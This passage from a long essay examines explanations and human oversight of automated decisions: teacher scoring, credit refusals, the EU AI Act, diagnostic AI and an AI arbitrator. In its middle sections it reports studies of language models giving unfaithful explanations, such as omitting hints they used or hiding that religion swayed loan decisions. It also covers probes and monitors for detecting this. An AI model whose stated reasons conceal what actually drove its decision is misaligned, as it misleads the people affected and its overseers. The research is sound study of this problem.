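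The judge compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. A general description of the method was not enough in either case. The judge let SAS keep its secrets, but wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy".

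The judge let the due process claim go to trial but dismissed the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores were irrational. One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that fairly good evidence linked the scores to effective teaching. The two sides settled later in 2017. According to a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement effectively ended the use of these scores to dismiss teachers in Houston.

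The judge distinguished between whether the software had calculated a score correctly and whether the score measured good teaching. This distinction matters more as systems improve. A model that evaluates teachers better than any head teacher could still be given the wrong class list. A teacher needs access to the data to show this error, but doesn't need any skill at evaluating teachers.

CK and the Houston teachers needed different explanations. A short, plain-language account would help CK decide whether to complain, but it would not have revealed a coding error in Houston. The expert's full list might reveal such an error, but few phone customers could use it. A good system would provide both and send the full details to someone able to rerun the calculation. The EU's procedure for trade secrets could allow this if the authority or court used its access to test the explanation as well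 as to decide who may read it.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

CK's right to an explanation applies to solely automated decisions, so the fourth Uber driver could not rely on it once the Amsterdam court accepted that a person had been involved. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. Anyone who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

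Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. But Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system. A phone company might be able to explain only that it received a low score and refuses customers with low scores, which would be accurate but of little use. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups that campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

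It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules that classify credit scoring and similar systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter but depends on that classification, so a company could argue that it does not have to give anyone an explanation before then.

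### Factor weights and counterfactuals

Companies usually explain a narrow model's decision in one of two ways. They list the factors that counted for and against the applicant, with the weight of each, or they give a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have produced a different result. For example, if a lender requires 45 points and an applicant gets 31, the list would show how many points each factor added or took away, and the counterfactual would describe a change that would have earned the applicant at least 14 more points.

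| Factor | Applicant | Rule | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,800 | 2 per €100 | 36 |
| Years at current address | 2 | 5 per year | 10 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −15 each | −15 |
| Total | | | 31 |

The table is itself an explanation by factor weights, and it also yields several counterfactuals. The applicant is 14 points short. She would have been accepted with €700 more a month, with three more years at her address, or without the missed payment, which would have given her 46 points.

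All three statements are true, but they are useful for different things. The one about income shows her how to qualify in future. The one about the missed payment shows her what to check today, and if she paid that bill, she can send the receipt. A lender that mentions only her income hides her best ground for appeal, even though its explanation is true. Lenders should therefore have to disclose any recorded fact that, if wrong, would be enough by itself to reverse the decision.

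Neither kind of explanation shows whether a missed payment ought to cost 15 points. To answer that, someone needs repayment records for many borrowers.

Counterfactuals have an advantage when a model is too complicated to set out in a table like this one. The lender can change the income and run the model again, however many factors interact inside it. As long as the lender does this, the statement will be true of the model. But a complicated model has a very large number of counterfactuals, and someone must choose which ones to put in the letter.

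Lenders can now have a language model write the letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes one by Claude Sonnet 4.6, explaining why a credit model refused a loan. The credit model put the applicant's risk at 70%, above the limit of 25%. The letter names the 48-month term as the most important factor, compares it with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants, and recommends a term closer to 18. It does not give the risk for an 18-month loan. If that risk is 40%, an applicant who follows the advice will be refused again.

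### True reasons that leave people refused

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study gave 20 language models the rules and facts behind refusals by seven rule-based systems, including three for American public benefits, and asked the models to explain the decisions. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify them. A small model, Gemma-4-12B, correctly cited the assets but left out the home, so the family could reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again.

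The rules were exact, so Arunkumar V could calculate whether any change to the facts cited in an explanation would reverse the refusal. In six of the seven systems, an explanation that named only one of several reasons almost never gave people a way to qualify. For refusals with several reasons, explanations from the leading commercial models cited enough facts 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. The leading models averaged 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

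Three AI judges asked whether the explanations were correct gave high marks to 84% to 89% of them, but these marks hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge separated the two almost perfectly. A human reviewer could ask the same question. Three small models did much better when they received the complete list of reasons, naming enough facts in 95% of cases on average. This suggests that the decision software should produce the reasons and the language model should only put them into plain words.

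### When a language model writes its own reasons

That solution depends on having exact rules. Suppose a lender gives a language model the applicant's whole file: payslips, two years of bank statements and a letter about a period of illness. The model refuses the loan and writes a paragraph of reasons. There is no table of points to check those reasons against, and the model could have written convincing ones whatever had caused the refusal.

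*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways such an explanation can be unfaithful. An *incomplete* explanation leaves out factors that influenced the answer, and an *unsound* one includes factors that did not.

The usual test for incompleteness is to plant a hint. In a careful version described in *CRoS* (2026), researchers choose questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and ask again. If the model switches to that wrong answer, the hint very probably caused the change. A second model then checks whether the first model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, acknowledges the hint's influence. If the hint changes 80 answers and the chain of thought acknowledges its influence in 20 of those cases, the score is 25%.

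Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this type of test on models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In a 2026 follow-up, summarised in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted hint use as well as an AI monitor did after reading the complete reasoning.

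Planted hints are artificial, and an applicant's file seldom contains the answer. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested models on ordinary decisions about hiring, university admissions and loans. They made pairs of applications that differed in one respect and looked for factors that changed a model's decisions without appearing in its reasons. One pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 approved one application and rejected the other. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as prohibitive in the rejected application and as outweighed by other strengths in the approved one. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion changed the decision.

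A reviewer who read only the rejection would find an accurate figure and a sensible argument. She would need to see both applications to notice anything wrong, but a real applicant has no matched counterpart for comparison. However, most of the effects Arcuschin and colleagues detected in hiring were small, around three to five percentage points, and the models often cited the factors that influenced their decisions.

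Other evidence favours models' explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, reading a model's explanation helps other models predict its behaviour in similar cases. About 7% of the explanations from leading models were so misleading that all the predictors got the next case wrong, compared with about 15% for small models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task, so explanations of hard decisions may be more reliable than the hint tests suggest. But as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, a model can need its written reasoning and still leave out something that affected the result.

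A lender studying how its model generally behaves might accept an explanation tool with a 7% error rate. The same rate is worse for a refused applicant, who receives only one explanation and cannot tell whether it is misleading.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even a faithful explanation protects people only if its readers use it well. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The human and AI together were no more accurate with explanations than when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

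Showing people how a model works can even distract them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see a simple model's factors and weights were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

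Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues got a better result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which participants solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people relied on the AI's wrong answers less often when the explanation made the answers easy to check, for instance by marking the proposed route. Checking whether a marked line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze.

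These results fit together if explanations help mainly by making answers easier to check. The receipt for the supposedly missed payment lets the reviewer check the decision, much as the marked route let people check the AI's answer. A paragraph about the applicant's "limited financial resilience" gives her nothing to check, so it can only change how inclined she is to agree. Extra information does not always increase acceptance, though. In the lie-detection study, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, people went against the AI more often when it was more confident, especially when it accused someone of lying.

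### Human officials also rationalise

A defender of automated decisions can reply that human officials do not know their own reasons either. In an experiment reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they talked about quality, and nobody mentioned position. Similarly, a loan officer might reject an applicant because of his accent and sincerely believe the reason was the applicant's debts.

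This reply is right that the law should not hold machines to a standard of self-knowledge that people fail to meet. But machines are easier to test than people. Arcuschin and colleagues could give a model thousands of matched applications, whereas a loan officer would recognise the second copy of a file and remember her first answer.

But the comparison does not make unfaithful explanations harmless. A prejudiced loan officer affects her own applicants, and her colleagues may not share the prejudice. If many lenders use the same model, an applicant could face the same hidden bias at all of them. Lenders can test for this bias but applicants usually cannot, so applicants benefit from machines being easier to test only if someone has a duty to test them.

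### Reasons that someone can check

The law has never relied on officials having perfect insight into their own minds. The Texas court cited an older rule that a dismissed teacher must be told the cause "in sufficient detail so as to enable him to show any error". This suggests that every reason given for an AI decision must refer to a specific fact in the evidence and to the rule that makes it relevant. If the fact is wrong, the organisation must decide again without it, however the model reached its decision.

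For the lender, this would mean citing the missed payment, the bank statement that records it and the lending rule it breaks. The lender would also have to give every reason that would justify the refusal on its own, or the applicant could end up like the family in the housing example.

Models often fail even this modest test. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open models questions about films and people, with short profiles of the possible answers. Rastogi then asked them what was missing from a profile they had rejected. About 32% of their specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. A clerk could find such errors by reading the profile.

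Rastogi also tested whether the accurate complaints affected the choice by adding the missing fact to the rejected profile and asking the model to choose again. In the largest of his three runs, one group of models switched to that profile more often after he added the missing fact than after he added an irrelevant sentence. The effect was not consistent across models and designs, so a stated reason can be true and still have little to do with the choice.

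Checkable reasons therefore protect people against false premises but not against hidden influences. The debt ratio in the religion example would pass a check because it was accurate and relevant in both applications. To find such an influence, an auditor has to run matched applications through the system. The requirement is also harder to meet for some decisions. A lender can cite a missed payment, but a forecast built from hundreds of weak signals may have no single fact that justifies it. If lenders had to give one anyway, they would have an incentive to pick whichever fact sounded best.

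### False explanations and explanations beyond the reader

The explanation CK received was no use to her because it did not match the decision. An accurate explanation can also fail if its reader cannot follow it. Suppose the lender's model refused a loan because of a pattern across four hundred bank transactions, and its explanation lists each one with the correct weight. The explanation would score perfectly on a test for faithfulness, but neither the applicant nor the reviewer would know whether the pattern is a good reason to refuse her.

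When an explanation is false, someone needs access to the real system, a way to test what it does and the power to punish a company that misdescribes it. Rewriting a false explanation in plainer language only makes it more persuasive. An explanation that is true but too difficult needs a reader with more time, more training or better tools. The teachers' expert in Houston could have been that reader if SAS had given him everything. Summarising the explanation helps up to a point, but one page about four hundred transactions leaves out most of what the model used.

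The Court of Justice requires an explanation to be concise and to describe the procedure actually applied. A lender can easily do both for a score based on three factors. This becomes harder as models rely on subtler patterns, and a company may have to choose between a complete explanation and a readable one. It could give the applicant a short version and an expert the full one, but experts may not be able to follow it either, as already happens with some correct mathematical proofs. The applicant can still check that the transactions are hers, because that does not require understanding the model.

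## Doctors checking diagnostic AI under the EU's oversight duty

A radiologist who reviews an AI's reading of a scan has advantages over a benefits caseworker or a refused borrower. She has years of training, she sees the same image as the AI, and she can often examine the patient or order another test. Medicine is therefore a good place to test whether unaided human review can work when the AI outperforms the reviewer. Diagnostic AI also falls under Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's most detailed account of what a reviewer must be able to do.

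### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, these include almost all medical devices that use AI, except a narrow group that manufacturers can certify themselves. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override that output, and stop the system.

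*Keeping an Eye on AI* gives the example of software that highlights possible bleeding in head scans and attaches a probability. A radiologist using it would need to know which bleeds it tends to miss and what a score of 70% means, and to remember that she may be inclined to trust it too much. She must also be free to report that there is no bleeding, whatever the score, and be able to switch the software off.

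Article 14 mainly binds the company that makes the software, which must supply it in a form that lets people do these things. Under Article 26, the hospital must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the software, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the software presents a risk.

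Neither article requires anyone to show that patients do better when the radiologist can overrule the software. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, so a court could decide that a reviewer who adds errors is not overseeing "effectively", but the Act sets no threshold for effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require human involvement in AI-driven decisions, in less specific terms than the EU.

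The Act gives the patient less than it gives the reviewer. Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The right to an explanation in Article 86 has the same limit. Neither article covers a diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

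### The delay to 2027 and 2028

None of these high-risk rules apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The later date applies to most AI-enabled medical devices, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*.

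Devices already on the market by then will have to comply only if their makers significantly change the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older scanner tool without ever coming under Article 14. The regulation also softened the Act's general duty to promote AI literacy among staff, so organisations no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. It did not change Article 26's requirement for competent overseers.

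Article 14 might never apply to most diagnostic AI. Device manufacturers failed to get an exemption into the 2026 regulation, but the Commission had also proposed changes to the EU's medical device laws in December 2025. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, these would free medical AI from the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission later reinstated some of them. The European Parliament's health committee has since adopted a position that largely keeps the proposal, as RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

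### Knowing the system's limits and reading its output

A reviewer can know how accurate a system is and still make its results worse, as people did in the lie-detection study *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. In it, 373 members of the public judged whether short accounts of events such as car accidents were true. For one group, the AI was right 89% of the time. The researchers excluded anyone who could not identify the AI's accuracy afterwards.

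The study's scores of 0.90 for this AI and 0.76 for the people it guided are areas under the curve (AUC), not percentages of correct answers. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a higher truthfulness rating than a randomly chosen false one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. People made the ratings worse, but we can't tell from these scores how many of the AI's correct judgments they overturned.

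On a 100-point scale, participants rated accounts that this lie-detection AI called false about 17 points more truthful than it did, and accounts it called true only about 3 points less truthful. They tended to resist its more confident accusations, which is the opposite of correctly interpreting its output. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its ratings.

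The paper describes an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere that did measure accuracy. Software alone classified 69% of statements correctly, but when people could adjust or overrule its classifications, accuracy fell to about chance.

Doctors may do better than this, because radiologists are trained to read scans and would not feel rude agreeing with the system that a scan shows a bleed. Even so, telling a reviewer how accurate a system is, as Article 14 requires, does not ensure that she will give its output the right weight.

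The confidence a language model expresses may also be a poor guide to whether it is right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research on earlier models whose stated confidence was nearly always between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right. To interpret "95% sure" from such a model, a doctor would need a record of how often it had been right when it gave that figure.

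### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. In a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments in MRI scans, with and without AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, sees this as the failure that Article 14 anticipates but cannot prevent.

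The percentage is a share of the errors clinicians still make when using AI, so it does not mean that the AI did harm overall. Suppose clinicians make 20 errors per hundred scans alone and 11 with AI, and five of those 11 happen because they followed the AI. Automation bias then causes 45.5% of their errors with AI, although the AI has nearly halved the total.

In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, errors in AI suggestions lowered doctors' diagnostic scores even though the doctors had been trained to evaluate AI output critically. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. Real systems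 are wrong much less often, so the trial was a harsh test, but rarer errors are also easier to miss.

A warning about automation bias is a weak remedy if the bias comes from a heavy workload or a badly designed screen. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on the makers of AI does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The maker can put a notice on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. An inspector would also struggle to prove that a radiologist was unaware of the bias if her training had covered it.

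The aim itself is doubtful when the AI is much more competent than the radiologist, because the break-even arithmetic applies if she becomes more suspicious of everything it reports. Suspicion helps only if she can direct it at the readings that are likely to be wrong, and general awareness of automation bias doesn't help her identify them.

### Overriding the AI

The broadest evidence on combining human judgment with AI comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which pooled results from 106 experiments. The experiments measured how well people and an AI did a task separately and together. The analysis compared each combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

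Vaccaro and her co-authors used Hedges' *g* to put results from different tasks on one scale. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread, and it includes a slight correction for small samples. The last column of the table converts each *g* into points on an imaginary test where the better party, working alone, averages 80 and the standard deviation is 10.

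| Experiments | *g* | Average score together |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | 77.7 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 84.6 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | 74.6 |

In one of the experiments, people classified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. This is *complementarity*, where human and AI judgments combined are more accurate than either alone. In another, the task was to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they reached 69%, which was less accurate than the AI alone. A likely reason for the difference is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

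The result fits the break-even arithmetic, but *g* measures differences in scores, not the rates at which reviewers repair and spoil decisions, so it cannot go into the formula. The result also doesn't predict what would happen in a particular hospital. Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments predate today's language models and that many used simple classifiers. The results also varied enormously, and about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Tasks on which AI outperforms people may differ from other tasks in ways unrelated to the competence gap.

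*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) highlights another finding of the meta-analysis, that combinations of people and AI lost accuracy when making decisions but gained when creating something, such as a text. Diagnosis is a decision, but people with AI did better on average than people without it, so a hospital that gives AI to doctors who had none will probably get better diagnoses. It is less clear whether AI that a doctor can overrule would do better than AI alone.

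Trials with doctors show a similar pattern. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and they scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by doctors who had only the references. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access may have gained so little partly because of how they used it, since they had to question a chatbot instead of approving or rejecting a finished diagnosis.

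Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Nori and colleagues that found a larger gap. An AI system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were generalists facing unusually obscure diseases and could not look anything up or ask a colleague. The researchers also had ties to Microsoft, whose system they were testing. But AI has improved since both studies, so the gap on written cases has probably widened.

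*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied conditions closer to normal clinical work. Eight sleep specialists marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings, with and without AI. The AI alone and the specialists with AI both clearly outperformed the specialists working unaided, and AI also reduced disagreement among the specialists. However, the researchers scored everyone against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which gave the AI an advantage. The specialists benefited most when they did their own scoring first and then consulted an AI that showed the basis for its findings, so the design of the tool matters as well as the skill of the reviewer.

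### Stopping the AI and working without it

Pressing a stop button takes little diagnostic skill. The difficulty comes afterwards, when someone has to diagnose patients without the AI. A hospital that cannot do this will hesitate to press the button.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs that doctors may lose the skill they need to check AI. They studied colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the AI was introduced, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures. After AI had become routine, the figure for procedures done without it was 22.4%, about a fifth lower.

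Margondai and colleagues list several reasons for caution. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and only nineteen doctors took part. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, although one would expect both to fall if the doctors had really become worse. An earlier randomised trial found no benefit from this type of AI, which makes it harder to see how doctors could have come to depend on it.

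Evidence from aviation gives the concern some support. According to research that Margondai and colleagues cite, pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual flying skills but get worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do. The skills a doctor needs to oversee AI are much closer to these than to manual flying. However, studies of older technologies such as calculators found that students' skills improved, so loss of skill isn't inevitable.

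If doctors do lose skill, the competence gap widens both because the AI improves and because the doctors get worse. Hospitals could have doctors read some scans unaided each week to keep in practice, much as pilots train in simulators. They would have to choose the scans carefully, because patients might get a less accurate reading. Using scans whose results are already known would avoid that risk.

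### Ben Green's argument against oversight rules

In an influential 2022 article, Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than having no such rules. Governments adopt them, he wrote, on "an uninterrogated assumption: that people are able to effectively oversee algorithmic decision-making". If people cannot do this, the rules provide no protection. They also "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government", because they make a flawed system look safe enough to use and let officials blame the human overseer when it goes wrong.

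Green wanted agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports their proposed form of oversight. The public would review an agency's case before it could go ahead. Wilson and colleagues make a related complaint about companies that use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people when the human has no evident effect, which they call "humanwashing".

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI address part of this problem. Bauer notes that they do not let a company escape the high-risk rules by adding a reviewer who cannot actually overturn the output. Green's argument, however, applies equally to a radiologist who has full power to change the report but would usually make it worse.

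A radiologist who checks diagnostic AI can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. If the radiologist follows a wrong all-clear, her signature is on the report, and if she overrules a correct alarm, the logs record that she ignored a warning. In either case, the hospital can say that a doctor made the final decision.

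EU law may soon make manufacturers share more of the liability with doctors. Member states must adopt the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, and Bauer explains that courts will be able to presume a product defective when its technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. Injured patients will then have a better chance of winning a claim against the manufacturer and less reason to sue only the doctor.

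### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for judging whether a reviewer is in a position to do the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) explains them. The reviewer needs *causal power*, the means to intervene, and *epistemic access*, enough knowledge to recognise a risk and reduce it. She also needs *self-control*, which she would lack if exhausted or drunk, and *fitting intentions*, meaning she wants to do the job properly.

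A hospital can address three of these with money and good management, just as a benefits agency can give its caseworkers more time and authority. Articles 14 and 26 help most with authority and training, and contain little about motivation.

Reviewers can lose motivation quickly. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. A radiologist working through hundreds of correct readings could easily come to feel the same way.

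A competence gap undermines the condition of epistemic access. Training can teach the radiologist how the AI tends to fail, but she may have no way to recognise its mistakes if it finds patterns in scans that no human can see. She could meet the other three conditions and still not provide effective oversight. A regulator would have trouble noticing this because, as Bauer points out, it can check that the hospital appointed and trained someone but cannot judge her ability from the reports she signs. The hospital would have to test her, for example by adding scans with known results to her normal work and counting both the AI errors she catches and the correct AI readings she overturns.

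### What doctors can add to a more accurate AI

Defenders of human review reply that experiments leave out much of what doctors know. A written case contains only what its author thought relevant, and a scan doesn't include the patient's history. A doctor who asks about past injuries may learn of a fall from a ladder that explains a shadow the AI classified as disease. Like the Uber reviewer who calls the driver, she can use new information to correct the AI without being better at interpreting the original evidence.

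This reply holds even when the AI is much more competent than the doctor, as long as the doctor has information that the AI lacks. That advantage shrinks as hospitals connect AI to complete medical records and let it question patients. The doctor's advantage in physical examination may last longer, since robots remain far behind people at many physical tasks. But once she has felt the patient's abdomen, she can enter what she found and let the AI reconsider. If it weighs evidence better than she does, this will usually be safer than overruling it. She still contributes something valuable, but she does so by improving the AI's evidence rather than by judging its answer.

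Rarity by itself is a poor reason to expect the human to be right, because a case that is rare for one doctor may be familiar to a system trained on millions of records. The *New England Journal* cases were unusual, and the AI did far better on them than the doctors, although those doctors had no references. Those who reply that people cope better with unusual cases can point to ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles cited by Margondai and colleagues. People succeeded in 62% of attempts, while leading AI systems scored under 5% when it came out in 2025. Margondai and colleagues also note that human advantages of this kind have been shrinking.

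The reply works better for equipment failures and mix-ups. A nurse could see that something is wrong if the AI describes a left knee and the patient came in with an injured right one, or if a new scanner fault makes every image look diseased. Noticing such problems takes attention and some knowledge of the patient rather than superior diagnostic skill, so they remain good reasons to keep a human involved. They also suggest giving the doctor a narrower power than a general veto, such as sending a suspicious case for another scan or a second opinion. If she is wrong, this does less harm than an incorrect override.

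Oversight also exists to make someone answerable. A patient with a missed tumour deserves to hear what happened from someone who can act on it, however much more accurate than doctors the AI is on average. The hospital and the manufacturer should answer for a pattern of missed tumours, because the hospital can suspend the software under Article 26 and the manufacturer can retrain it. The radiologist should answer for what she controls, such as examining the patient and passing on her concerns.

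*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes the radiologist who corrects an individual report from people who oversee the whole system, such as a developer who watches for falling accuracy or a compliance officer who can require retraining. These overseers can check the AI's readings against biopsies, operations and later illnesses, even if they can't read a scan better than the AI. If biopsies begin to contradict the readings after a software update, they can have the hospital stop using the system.

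Even this depends on collecting the right outcomes. Doctors usually take a biopsy only when someone suspects disease, so they discover false alarms within weeks but may take years to find a tumour that the AI missed. To learn how often its AI is wrong, a hospital would need to follow up a random sample of the patients the AI cleared, including those whose radiologist agreed with it.

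## The AI arbitrator and the right to a human decision

A hospital can eventually compare an AI's reading of a scan with a biopsy, but most contract disputes have no similar check. Lawyers can tell a careful ruling from a careless one, but good lawyers often disagree about which side should win. This makes it harder to show that an AI outperforms a judge than that it outperforms a radiologist. Some people also believe that the losing side is entitled to a human decision even if the AI's would have been better.

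Arbitration is a useful example of both problems because AI already drafts decisions there. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a neutral person decide their dispute privately and to accept the result. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that administers such cases, launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025. The system handles construction disputes between two parties who rely on documents alone, with no witnesses.

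### How the AI arbitrator works

Suppose a subcontractor dug extra drains because the site manager told him to. The main contractor refuses to pay the $30,000 bill, citing a clause that requires written approval for extra work. The American Arbitration Association's web page for its AI Arbitrator explains how such a case would proceed.

Both companies must agree to use the AI, or the case goes through ordinary arbitration. They submit position statements, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises this material, and each side can correct the summary, for instance if it leaves out a text message in which the manager asked for the drains. The AI then produces a timeline and summaries of the case and its main issues, and the parties can comment on those too. They see nothing more until the award is issued. A human arbitrator edits the AI's account of the key issues and gives it feedback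 on its analysis of each one. The AI drafts an award, and the arbitrator revises it as needed, then signs and issues it.

The parties' check works because, like a suspended Uber driver reached by phone, they have information about the case that the AI doesn't have. But they never see the draft award, so if the AI gets the facts right but misreads the clause about written approval, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award is issued. The association could let both sides comment on the draft, although the losing side would probably use the chance to reargue the whole case.

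Law360 (2025) puts the training data at about 1,400 documents-only cases with awards, and Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026) puts it at more than 1,500. The association then refined the system with expert-labelled examples. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the aim is "to replicate a human judgment". A system built this way may be faster and more consistent than arbitrators, but to show that it also decides better than arbitrators, its makers would need a standard other than past awards.

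The association says that the AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) cites a larger time saving, also reported by the association, from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, or 40% to 50%.

The American Arbitration Association's published results do not include how often the human arbitrator changes the AI's draft. Its web page promises "100% Human Judgment", while an episode of its video series, *AI Arbitrator*, calls the future of arbitration "AI-led and human-guided". In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns that arbitrators could end up reviewing the AI's output instead of reasoning through cases themselves. A supporter of the project, writing in the association's *The AI Arbitrator* in May 2026, acknowledges that cynics expect rubber-stamping but believes arbitrators will be "extra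 vigilant" because they know they are part of an experiment. That may be true for the first hundred cases, but their vigilance is less likely to last once the work becomes routine.

A count of changes would not settle the question, since an arbitrator may change nothing because the draft is very good. A more informative test would have arbitrators decide a random sample of cases before seeing the AI's draft. Independent experts could then compare the two awards without knowing which one the AI wrote.

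### The award that a Quebec court annulled

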